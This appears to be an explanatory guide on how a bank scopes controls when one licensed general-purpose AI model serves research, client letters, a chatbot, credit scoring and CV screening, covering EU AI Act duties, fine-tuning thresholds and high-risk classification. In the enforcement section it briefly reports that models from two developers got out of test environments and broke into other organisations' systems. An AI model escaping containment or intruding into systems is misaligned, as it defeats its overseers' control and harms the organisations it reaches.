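# Scoping controls when one general-purpose AI model serves many regulated uses

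## Why one model can carry several sets of duties

A general-purpose AI model is an AI model that can do a wide range of tasks and that software makers can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar kind. A firm that licenses such a model often has more than one job for it. Consider a bank in the European Union that licenses one model from its developer and puts it to five uses:

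- summarising research for the bank's own analysts
- drafting letters for advisers, who edit them and send them to clients
- answering clients' questions through a chatbot
- assessing consumers' applications for credit
- screening the CVs of people who apply for jobs at the bank

The stakes differ between uses. An analyst who gets a bad summary can open the original paper, but someone the bank turns down for a loan or a job may never find out that the assessment was bad.

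The legal duties also differ. The developer owes some because of what the model is, regardless of how the bank uses it. Others depend on what a system is built for. Still others come from the bank's own business and would apply even if its staff did everything by hand.

The bank also needs controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a test, a filter, a human review or a record. It has to decide whether to set them per model, per use case or per deployment. If the bank only tests the model once, it learns nothing about whether loan officers read the assessments before they sign them. If it starts over for every installation, it repeats the same security review each time. One solution is to use inherited controls, which the bank establishes once at a higher level, such as the model, for the uses below to rely on. Someone still has to decide which controls can be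 inherited, which is hard while the bank's lawyers, engineers and suppliers mean different things by "model".

### From model to deployment

In the credit assessment, the chain starts with the developer, who trains the model and sells access to it. A loan officer can't use the model yet. The EU's 2024 AI Act also distinguishes models from AI systems. According to Recital 97, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface.

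A software vendor writes instructions for what the model should look for in a loan application, connects the model to a bank's customer records and adds a user interface. The result is an AI system, which is the working product built around a model, including its interface, instructions, data and tools.

The bank then decides how to use the product. A use case is a defined task that a firm does with AI, with a stated business purpose, users and affected people. Here, loan officers use the system to assess applications for personal loans, and it affects the applicants. If the bank later used the same product for small-business overdrafts, it would have a second use case, even though the software hadn't changed.

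The last level is the deployment, a single live installation of a use case with its own configuration, users, data, channel and country. The bank might run one deployment for branch staff in Ireland and another behind its website in Germany, where no loan officer sees an application unless the system flags it. The two should have different controls, even though they share every level above the deployment.

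| Link | In the credit example | Who acts | What they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The licensed language model | Developer | Training data, built-in safeguards, new versions |
| AI system | The credit assessment product | Software vendor | Instructions, data connections, stated purpose |
| Use case | Assessing applications for personal loans | Bank | Which loans, which staff, how far to rely on the output |
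| Deployment | The branch installation in Ireland | Bank, loan officer, client | Local settings, whether to follow an assessment, what the applicant discloses |

One model can be part of several systems, one system can serve several use cases, and one use case can have several deployments. The bank's analysts and advisers could well use the same office assistant for summarising and drafting, so five uses of one model may involve fewer than five systems. Such an assistant is a general-purpose AI system, meaning a system that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes.

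Real supply chains can be more complicated than this. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds a fine-tuner, a company that trains an existing model further on data from its own field. One company can also hold several positions in the chain at once. Teichmann argues for spreading duties along the chain partly because each company controls different things. The developer chooses the architecture and curates the training data, but the organisation that runs the system can make sure that a human checks the output, which the developer cannot do. That organisation depends on what the companies above it disclose, which is why, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, model providers must inform downstream system providers about a model's capabilities and limitations.

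### Legal roles and everyday words

Under *Article 3* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, "deployer" is a legal role held by a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. The bank is therefore one deployer with many deployments. The vendor's engineer who installs the product is not its deployer, even though in everyday speech the engineer has "deployed" it. The loan officer is not a deployer either, because they work under the bank's authority, and neither is the private client who asks the chatbot about a savings account.

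Under the same article, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the credit example, the developer is the provider of the model and the vendor is the provider of the system. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own credit tool and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

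Article 3 does not define "use case" or "deployment". Its nearest term is "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends for a system, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A use case is the bank's own description of how it uses the system, so it can differ from the vendor's intended purpose. For example, a vendor might sell an assistant for office correspondence, and a manager in the bank's personnel department might start using it to rank job applicants. The bank would then have a new use case, even though the vendor's documents had not changed.

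The term "model" causes the most trouble. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. According to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the draft defined a model as a method or approach that converts assumptions and input data into outputs such as estimates or decisions. That definition seems broad enough to cover a statistical credit scorecard with a dozen variables. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is much narrower, requiring significant generality and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A risk manager used to the broad meaning may call the entire credit product "the model", while the developer means only the part that it trained.

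### The objection from the securities industry

MAS defined each term separately. A system could comprise one or more models along with other components, and a use case was the specific real-world context in which a firm applied them. But according to Baker McKenzie's account, MAS addressed most of its expectations to any "AI use case, system or model", including those on the inventory, risk rating, testing and human oversight.

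In its 30 January 2026 reply to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with about 150 member firms, urged MAS to avoid using "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably and to adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system. It argued that risk depends on how a firm uses AI and is not determined by the model (ASIFMA, 2026).

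The complaint about wording is partly fair. The "or" may have been deliberate, since the draft let firms calibrate controls to whatever was relevant to the use case, system or model, and so left them to choose the level. But firms still need a way to make that choice. For the credit use case, for example, human oversight means a loan officer with the time and authority to overrule an assessment. It is much harder to say what human oversight of a licensed model would mean inside a bank.

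The argument about risk goes too far, and it comes from a body whose members would gain from lighter rules. A flaw in the shared model can affect all five of the bank's uses on the same day, and a review of any one use would not reveal how heavily the bank depends on a single supplier. EU legislators accepted that some risk comes from the model itself, and the Act's definition of systemic risk covers risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. ASIFMA partly concedes that models matter when it reports elsewhere in its letter that firms worry about frequent, unannounced changes to third-party AI products. It suggests that notification duties focus on the general-purpose AI providers with whom firms contract directly.

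MAS issued its final AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, with some sections due from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028. CNA reports, in *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), that firms will also be accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. A bank in Singapore that licenses a model therefore cannot leave responsibility for it to the developer.

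### Reading a rule at the wrong level

If the bank mistakes a rule about a use for a rule about the model, it may put research summaries through the checks that CV screening needs, only because both run on the same model. Worse, it may treat its approval of the model as approval of CV screening. If it mistakes a rule about the model for a rule about each use, five teams look for the same documents on training data, which only the developer has.

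One of the harder cases in ASIFMA's letter concerns AI agents, a loose name for AI that carries out tasks in several steps, often using other software as tools. The association asked whether several agents built on one underlying system need separate entries in a firm's use-case inventory, which is its register of AI uses with an owner, a risk rating and the controls for each. It feared the list would become unmanageable. The European Commission explains that, under EU law, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. That places agents on the chain but doesn't determine how many use cases they involve. The definition of a use case is more helpful for this. Two agents that each handle part of the same loan assessment belong to one use case, while a single agent that drafts client letters and ranks CVs belongs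 to two.

The draft also excluded some tools from its scope, including those that summarise research papers. ASIFMA asked why, arguing that a tool that can generate content for clients should count as an integrated part of the business. At the bank, a research summary may stay on the analyst's screen, or an adviser may paste it into a client letter. If the bank exempts only the analysts' use rather than the whole tool, its controls still cover the adviser's letter.

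MAS proposed to rate each use case's risk materiality, meaning how much the use case matters, on at least impact, complexity and reliance (how far people depend on the output). Most of ASIFMA's members did not want complexity as a primary factor, arguing that a simple model can affect clients badly while a complicated internal tool may do little harm. The bank's five uses give this view some support, because they all run on the same model, so its complexity cannot separate research summaries from CV screening. The systems around the model may differ in complexity, but impact and reliance have to account for most of the difference in ratings.

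Emergency shutdown raises the same issue. ASIFMA asked when MAS would expect a true kill switch and when a narrower measure would do, such as disabling one function or falling back on another route. If the bank's only switch cuts off the whole model, the bank can't stop a chatbot that is giving clients wrong answers without also stopping loan assessments and every other use of the model, so staff will hesitate to use the switch.

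### Three triggers

Identifying the fact that triggers a duty helps to find the right level for it. Three triggers cover most of the duties a bank or adviser will meet.

A model that is general and capable enough counts as a general-purpose AI model under the EU Act, however its provider markets it, and that status alone gives the provider duties. The bank's decisions about chatbots or loans don't add to or remove these duties, though the bank relies on the information the provider produces to meet them.

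The duties that apply to a system depend partly on the purpose its provider states for it. Some intended purposes make a system "high-risk" under the EU Act, which is the strictest tier for systems the Act permits. A firm may also write "high-risk" in its own inventory for any use it rates as serious, but that rating doesn't affect the system's legal class.

Some duties depend on what activity the firm carries out. Banks and advisers, for example, must follow conduct rules on how they treat clients, including rules on suitability of advice, fair communications, supervision and records. A personal recommendation is advice on a specific investment, presented as suitable for a person or based on that person's circumstances. It remains one whether an adviser wrote all of it or a model wrote the draft. These duties attach to the use case, and often to the deployment, because the country and the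 channel affect which rulebook applies.

The triggers work independently, so one use can set off several of them, and a change in use can set off another even if the technology stays the same. When an adviser copies a research summary into a letter to a client, the model and the vendor's documents don't change, but the bank is now communicating with a client. If the letter presents an investment as suitable for that client, the bank is also giving advice.

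## What EU law requires of the model itself

Chapter V of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the developer. The bank still needs to know these duties because they determine which documents it can expect, and because it becomes a provider itself if it changes a model heavily enough.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model gives a developer no number to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model should normally count if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one piece of computer arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total used in training is the model's training compute.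 For many large language models, a simple formula gives a rough estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²², just under the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which brings it to 1.3 × 10²³, just over the threshold.

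The threshold of 10²³ training operations is only an indicator. A model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations. A model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations is still general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

The Act itself sets a second threshold, at 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Systemic risk is any risk from those capabilities that could have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

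The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or of learning that it will, which may be before training has finished. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

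### What the provider owes

Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and the results, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers
- give information to firms that want to build AI systems on the model
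- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have reserved their rights
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce the documentation, supply the information for other firms or appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. A bank that downloads an open model may therefore have to work from what the developer chose to publish. A model labelled "open" doesn't qualify for the exception if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

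*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The bank benefits from these duties too, but they give the provider no reason to check whether the bank's chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee, because they concern risks on the scale of the EU.

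These duties apply throughout the model's life. The European Commission treats a model as the same model when its original provider trains it further, so the provider updates the existing documents rather than starting a new set. A model's answers can therefore change while it legally remains the same model, which is one reason the bank needs its own rules for handling new versions.

### When fine-tuning makes the bank a provider

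The bank might fine-tune its licensed model on old client letters so that drafts match its house style. The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model but doesn't specify when the firm that fine-tuned it becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this test applies only to firms other than the original provider.

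For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The bank has 250,000 letters of about 300 words each, or roughly 100 million tokens. Adjusting every parameter in one pass over them takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶), or 4.2 × 10¹⁹, operations. The bank would need 50,000 times as much compute to reach the one-third threshold. Three passes would count as three times the compute, still short by a factor of about 17,000.

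The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the result depends on how much text the bank trains on. For this model, the bank would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens.

The bank often won't know how much compute the developer used. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The table uses 100 million tokens for every situation, and its model sizes are illustrative.

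| Original model | Line for becoming a provider | Bank's fine-tuning | How many times short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters, systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁰ | about 5,600 |
| 8 billion parameters, no systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | about 6,900 |

The fixed thresholds are usually stricter than those based on the original model's actual training compute, because they are set at a third of the minimum compute for the model's class. If the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of its actual compute would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A firm that trained it on another trillion tokens would use 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the fixed threshold but well below a third of the actual compute. Few banks will ever attempt this, but one that does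 should first get the developer's compute figure.

Training compute covers only work that updates a model's parameters, so many common ways of adapting a model don't count towards it, such as writing instructions for a chatbot or letting it search a bank's product documents. A bank that fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service may not be the one modifying the model. The Commission decides this case by case, looking at who controls the parameters.

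The test is weak because it measures the compute used to modify a model rather than the effect of the modification. A firm might use very little compute to remove a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks, and that could change the systemic risk considerably. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and its guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. This weakness makes no practical difference to a bank that trains a model to write in its house style, because the compute is far below the threshold and the effect on risk is similarly small, but a bank that deliberately removed safeguards would be unwise to rely on the compute test alone.

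If a firm's modification is large enough to make it a provider, its Article 53 duties are limited to that modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modified version is presumed to have it too, so the firm must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

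A bank can also become a model provider without fine-tuning, in two ways. The first is to train its own general-purpose model. The rules can apply even if the bank keeps the model in-house, because the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a firm uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights. Loan assessment and CV screening both seem to qualify. The second is to use a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU. If the bank's New York office licenses such a model and the bank builds it into a system for staff in Ireland, the bank becomes the model's provider and must document training it didn't carry out.

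Under Article 25 of the Act, whether the bank is the provider of a high-risk AI system depends on facts other than these, and the bank can become one without any fine-tuning.

### What to obtain from the provider

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information that a model provider must by law give to firms that build AI systems on its model. If the bank builds its own chatbot, it is one of these firms and can ask the provider directly. For the credit assessment product, the vendor is entitled to the information, so the bank's contract should require the vendor to pass it on.

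| What the provider must supply | What the bank can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of system | Check that the developer means the model for such work | How well it does the bank's version of the task |
| Acceptable use policy and licence | Rule out uses that the developer forbids | Whether a permitted use is lawful for a bank |
| Release date, distribution methods and relevant software versions | Record what it is running | Whether answers have changed since the bank's last test |
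| Architecture, number of parameters, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Estimate fine-tuning compute and see whether a long loan file fits | Whether the model overlooks a detail in that file |
| Instructions, tools and infrastructure for integration, and links with other software | Build and connect the system | Whether the finished system is reliable |
| Type, origin and curation of the training, testing and validation data | Look for gaps, such as little text in a client's language | How often those gaps cause mistakes |

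The list does not include evaluation results, error rates or the training compute figure that the bank would need for the one-third test. All three belong to the separate documentation for authorities, so the AI Office can demand test results that the developer may decline to show the bank. The bank can still ask for those results when negotiating the contract, and a large customer has some bargaining power.

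Even with the provider's full test results, the bank would not know how often its chatbot is wrong. The provider might report that the model answers 95% of a public set of finance questions correctly. But the bank's clients ask about the bank's own products, often in half a sentence, and the answers depend on the bank's instructions and on whether the chatbot finds the current price list. The chatbot's error rate could therefore be 1% or 20%. To measure it, the bank has to run a sample of real client questions through the finished system and have someone who knows the products mark the answers. The provider's evidence can still save the bank from repeating work on the model's general properties, provided the bank checks that it can rely on that evidence.

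The wording of the Act also limits what the bank can demand. Article 53 requires the provider to supply information that lets firms meet their obligations under the Act itself. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101* page, firms need to understand the model to meet their duties under "this or other regulations", which would include financial rules. But a recital explains a law and does not create duties. A bank that needs material for its financial regulator is safer securing it by contract than relying on the recital. The provider may also withhold trade secrets.

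Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a bank still using such a model may find that the documents don't exist yet.

If a provider refuses to supply information it is required to give, a firm that builds on the model can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The firm has to identify itself, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for the complaint. A bank that only uses a vendor's finished product would have to get the vendor to complain.

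### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A fine would fall on the provider, but a recall would also affect the bank, because it could remove the model behind all five uses at once.

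Most large providers will try to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary measures that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few with the most advanced models (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM.

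The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means and can expect more requests for information. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that the provider complies, because only harmonised European standards can do that. The bank has reason to expect decent documents from a signatory, but it still has to read them.

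The first serious test of these powers concerns the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 both disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Commission spokesperson's account that later questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have since changed.

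By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or possibly January. Some press reports already describe the Commission as "investigating", which is fair in the everyday sense, but a bank recording its supplier's legal status should distinguish requests for information from formal proceedings.

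Some lawyers doubt that the Act's rules cover the incidents, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. According to Bloomberg's sources, they could still count as a failure of risk assessment. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argue that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check. The groups are campaigning for stricter enforcement, but their point also applies to the bank, which is usually even less able than the AI Office to check a developer's statements.

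### Why suitable advice is a separate matter

Articles 53 and 55 don't ask the developer to consider a client's circumstances, even though these can make a recommendation bad. Suppose two clients ask the bank's chatbot whether to move their savings into a fund of small-company shares, and it recommends the fund to both. One is 35, has a steady income and won't need the money for twenty years. The other is 70 and needs it next spring to pay for a care home. The model, its documentation, its copyright policy and its security are the same in both conversations. The recommendation is bad for the second client because of circumstances the developer has never seen.

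The duty to reduce systemic risk concerns harm that can spread widely, so it doesn't cover a single pensioner being put in the wrong fund. If the same flaw steered clients of many banks into the same fund, the harm might come closer to the definition of systemic risk, but the developer would still be assessing a risk to the market and not whether the fund suited any one person.

The European Commission states that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act, and the thresholds do not affect conduct rules. If the bank replaced its licensed model with one too small and narrow for Chapter V to apply, the developer's duties under that chapter would no longer apply, but the bank would still owe the 70-year-old the same care.

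## When a use makes the system high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts separate duties on AI systems, and the heaviest depend on what a system is for. Two products built on the same model can fall into different classes, so the bank has to assess each system individually. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and rarely concerns a bank. The second applies to the specific uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment and access to essential services.

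For the details, firms have to work from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission published on 19 May 2026, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). Even the final version won't be binding, but the guidelines show how the Commission expects supervisors to read the Act.

### The test in order

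Before it sells a system or puts it into use, the provider has to work through five questions:

1. Is the product an AI system as the Act defines it?
2. What purpose does the provider intend it for?
3. Does Annex III list that purpose?
4. If so, does one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Does the system profile people? If it does, no exception is available.

Any product built on a language model is an AI system, because it infers from its input how to produce its output. A spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts with a fixed formula probably isn't one, so the high-risk rules don't apply to it, although a wrong formula can do as much damage as a faulty AI system.

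The provider's own documents and sales material settle the second question. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". A listed purpose doesn't have to be the main one. A tool sold mainly for monitoring existing loans but also for scoring new applicants is high-risk. Reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines separately, falls outside the intended purpose.

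Adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. The Commission reasons that a reviewer can't change what the system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system. So the loan officer who signs off each assessment in the Irish branches doesn't affect how the vendor must classify the credit product.

### Annex III in finance

Three entries matter most to a bank or insurer. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and point 4(a) covers recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk uses. Two of the bank's five uses are therefore on the list, while research summaries, client letters and a chatbot for general questions are not.

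The part of the draft guidelines on Annex III works through many financial examples. The table combines some of them with the recruitment entry.

| Purpose of the system | Listed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring applicants for consumer credit or a mortgage | Yes | It affects people's access to money |
| Setting interest rates and nothing else | No | Pricing is separate from creditworthiness, unless one system does both |
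| Detecting fraud in credit applications | No | The Act exempts fraud detection, provided it is the main purpose |
| Assessing a company from its accounts | No | A company is not a natural person |
| Valuing a house offered as collateral | No | The system assesses the house and not the borrower |
| Lending against a client's securities (margin credit) | No | The Commission doesn't count this as an essential service |
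| Checking whether a product suits a client | No | It plays no part in a credit assessment |
| Accepting or pricing life or health insurance | Yes | Point 5(c) names both |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No | Point 5(c) is limited to life and health |
| Screening job applicants' CVs | Yes | Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection |

The European Commission treats premium credit cards and "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans" as non-essential, and so outside point 5(b). But a system used for both essential and non-essential services is high-risk, and the provider must show that its system serves only the non-essential kind. The bank's personal loans might pay for a new boiler or a holiday, so its credit product is high-risk. The exclusion also seems open to challenge, because point 5(b) doesn't distinguish between kinds of loan and only the heading above it mentions essential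 services.

If the bank extended the credit product to small-business overdrafts, whether the system was high-risk would depend on the customer and the data. Sole traders are natural persons, but in the Commission's view a system that uses only business data isn't evaluating the person. A system used for loans to companies also falls outside the high-risk category, even if the bank checks the owner who backs the loan.

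Many banks use their own models of borrower default to calculate how much capital they must hold. A system that does only this is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the bank also uses it to decide on loan applications. If the bank runs two systems and one feeds its results to the other, only the one that scores applicants is high-risk. Whether a bank has two systems depends on the case, and the bank may have to describe each system's components, objectives and interfaces to prove that they are separate.

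Banks can also come under point 5(c), the insurance entry. Many sell life insurance that pays off a loan if the borrower dies, and a system used to accept applicants or set premiums for this insurance is covered. The Commission also includes private long-term care insurance and some personal pension products, but excludes insurance-based investments. Point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection.

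Annex III doesn't list investment advice, and the list is exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it. Financial rules on suitability protect clients from bad advice instead, although a client can lose more through bad advice than through a refused loan. In the draft, the Commission expressly places suitability checks outside point 5(b), and it doesn't count buying shares as an essential service.

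The Commission is also lenient towards chatbots that help people apply for credit. In its view, a chatbot can explain the form and even tell applicants how their answers might affect their chance of approval without being high-risk, as long as it plays no part in the bank's own assessment. That seems generous, because an applicant told that approval is unlikely may give up, and the bank will have no refusal on record.

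The law firm Cuatrecasas describes the draft's interpretation of recruitment uses as broad and functional. Annex III lists analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A vendor is therefore unlikely to keep its CV screener off the list by calling it a productivity tool.

### The exceptions and the effect of profiling

A system with a listed purpose can still avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it has little influence on the decision. The Act allows this for four kinds of task:

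- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting loan applications by product or turning scanned payslips into structured data
- improving the result of finished human work, such as making a loan officer's written reasons clearer without changing the conclusion
- finding decisions that depart from earlier patterns, after staff have made them and with proper human review of what the system finds
- a preparatory task, such as finding the parts of the bank's lending policy that apply to a case

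The Commission interprets all four exemptions narrowly. A tool that scores or ranks applications, or labels documents "useful" or "less useful", does more than a procedural task. A tool that recommends a decision in a particular case does more than a preparatory task.

Profiling rules out all four exceptions in Article 6(3). EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or performance at work. Any tool that assesses whether an applicant can repay a loan does this, so the vendor of the credit product can't use the exceptions. The same applies to software that evaluates candidates from their CVs. A tool that only copies figures from payslips into a form probably doesn't profile anyone.

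A hiring system can profile people other than the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks hiring decisions for departures from company policy could fit the exception for finding unusual patterns, but it also evaluates the recruiters who held the interviews. This counts as profiling, so the provider can't use the exception.

Vendors can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. Suppose one AI agent extracts an applicant's income from payslips, another summarises their spending, and another recommends approval or refusal. The payslip agent might qualify for an exception on its own, but because the agents work together on a credit decision, the Commission would classify them together as one high-risk system. A component stays exempt only if it is separable and its output doesn't materially influence how the bank examines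 an individual case.

The provider decides whether an exception applies, but it must document its reasons beforehand and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. A bank can look up a vendor's entry before it buys. If the vendor claims that its credit product performs only a preparatory task, but the product recommends refusing an applicant in a demonstration, the bank has reason to doubt the classification. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules.

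### Paragraph 12 and general-purpose assistants

The intended purpose of a general-purpose assistant is hard to pin down, because its supplier sells it for almost any office task. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the Commission looks at everything the supplier has written about the product, including instructions, contracts, usage policy and advertising. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

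An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the supplier's other materials contradict it. Suppose a supplier's terms forbid customers to evaluate job applicants with its assistant, while its website features a retailer that halved its shortlisting time by doing that. On the Commission's reading, the supplier intends the assistant for recruitment. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

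Suppliers have good reason to object to paragraph 12. Taken literally, it would put nearly every assistant advertised for "any task" in the high-risk class, and suppliers would have to test and document each assistant for uses in several unrelated fields. Almost any general assistant can give an opinion on a loan application, mark an exam or sift asylum claims, and anyone can foresee that some customers will try these uses.

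Paragraph 12 also raises a legal difficulty because it relies partly on foreseeability to establish intention. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and it defines foreseeable misuse separately. A supplier that has never mentioned lending could fairly argue that it hasn't specified lending as a purpose.

A supplier can stay out of the high-risk class by setting genuine limits on use. The Commission accepts in the draft that a system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. A supplier could state in its usage policy and instructions that customers must not use the assistant to judge whether a person can repay a loan, and keep lending out of its advertising. Paragraph 12 doesn't require a technical block, though one would make the exclusion more credible. The supplier would lose some sales, but it could still offer lenders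 a separate, properly documented product. The burden of being high-risk may also be smaller than it appears, because the Commission would limit the compliance check on a multi-purpose credit-scoring system to its high-risk purpose.

This reply is convincing when a supplier forbids a use in its terms but advertises it. It is weaker when the supplier has said nothing about lending, because a court could well decide that silence doesn't amount to an intention. The bank shouldn't assume that paragraph 12 will make the supplier responsible.

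Suppliers' usage policies often permit these uses on conditions. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 classed investment advice, loan approvals, creditworthiness decisions and CV screening as high-risk uses. It allowed them, but required review by a qualified professional and disclosure that AI was involved when the output reached consumers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions about employment, credit or insurance without human review. They also prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

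Policies like these allow lending and hiring uses with a human in the loop, so they don't exclude those uses in the way paragraph 12 requires. Having a human in the loop doesn't change the classification. If a supplier sells a finished assistant on such terms and advertises it for every department, the assistant is probably high-risk under the Commission's reading. A firm that only licenses the model is in a different position, because a model alone is not an AI system. Anthropic's "high-risk" label has no more legal effect than a bank's own rating, and it covers investment advice, which Annex III leaves out. The bank should check which version of the policy its contract refers to, because suppliers often revise these documents.

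### Three ways for the bank to become the provider

A bank that buys a finished system is normally its deployer. Article 25(1) makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves, if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. An example is offering the vendor's credit product to other lenders under the bank's brand. The bank and the vendor can agree in their contract to divide the duties differently.
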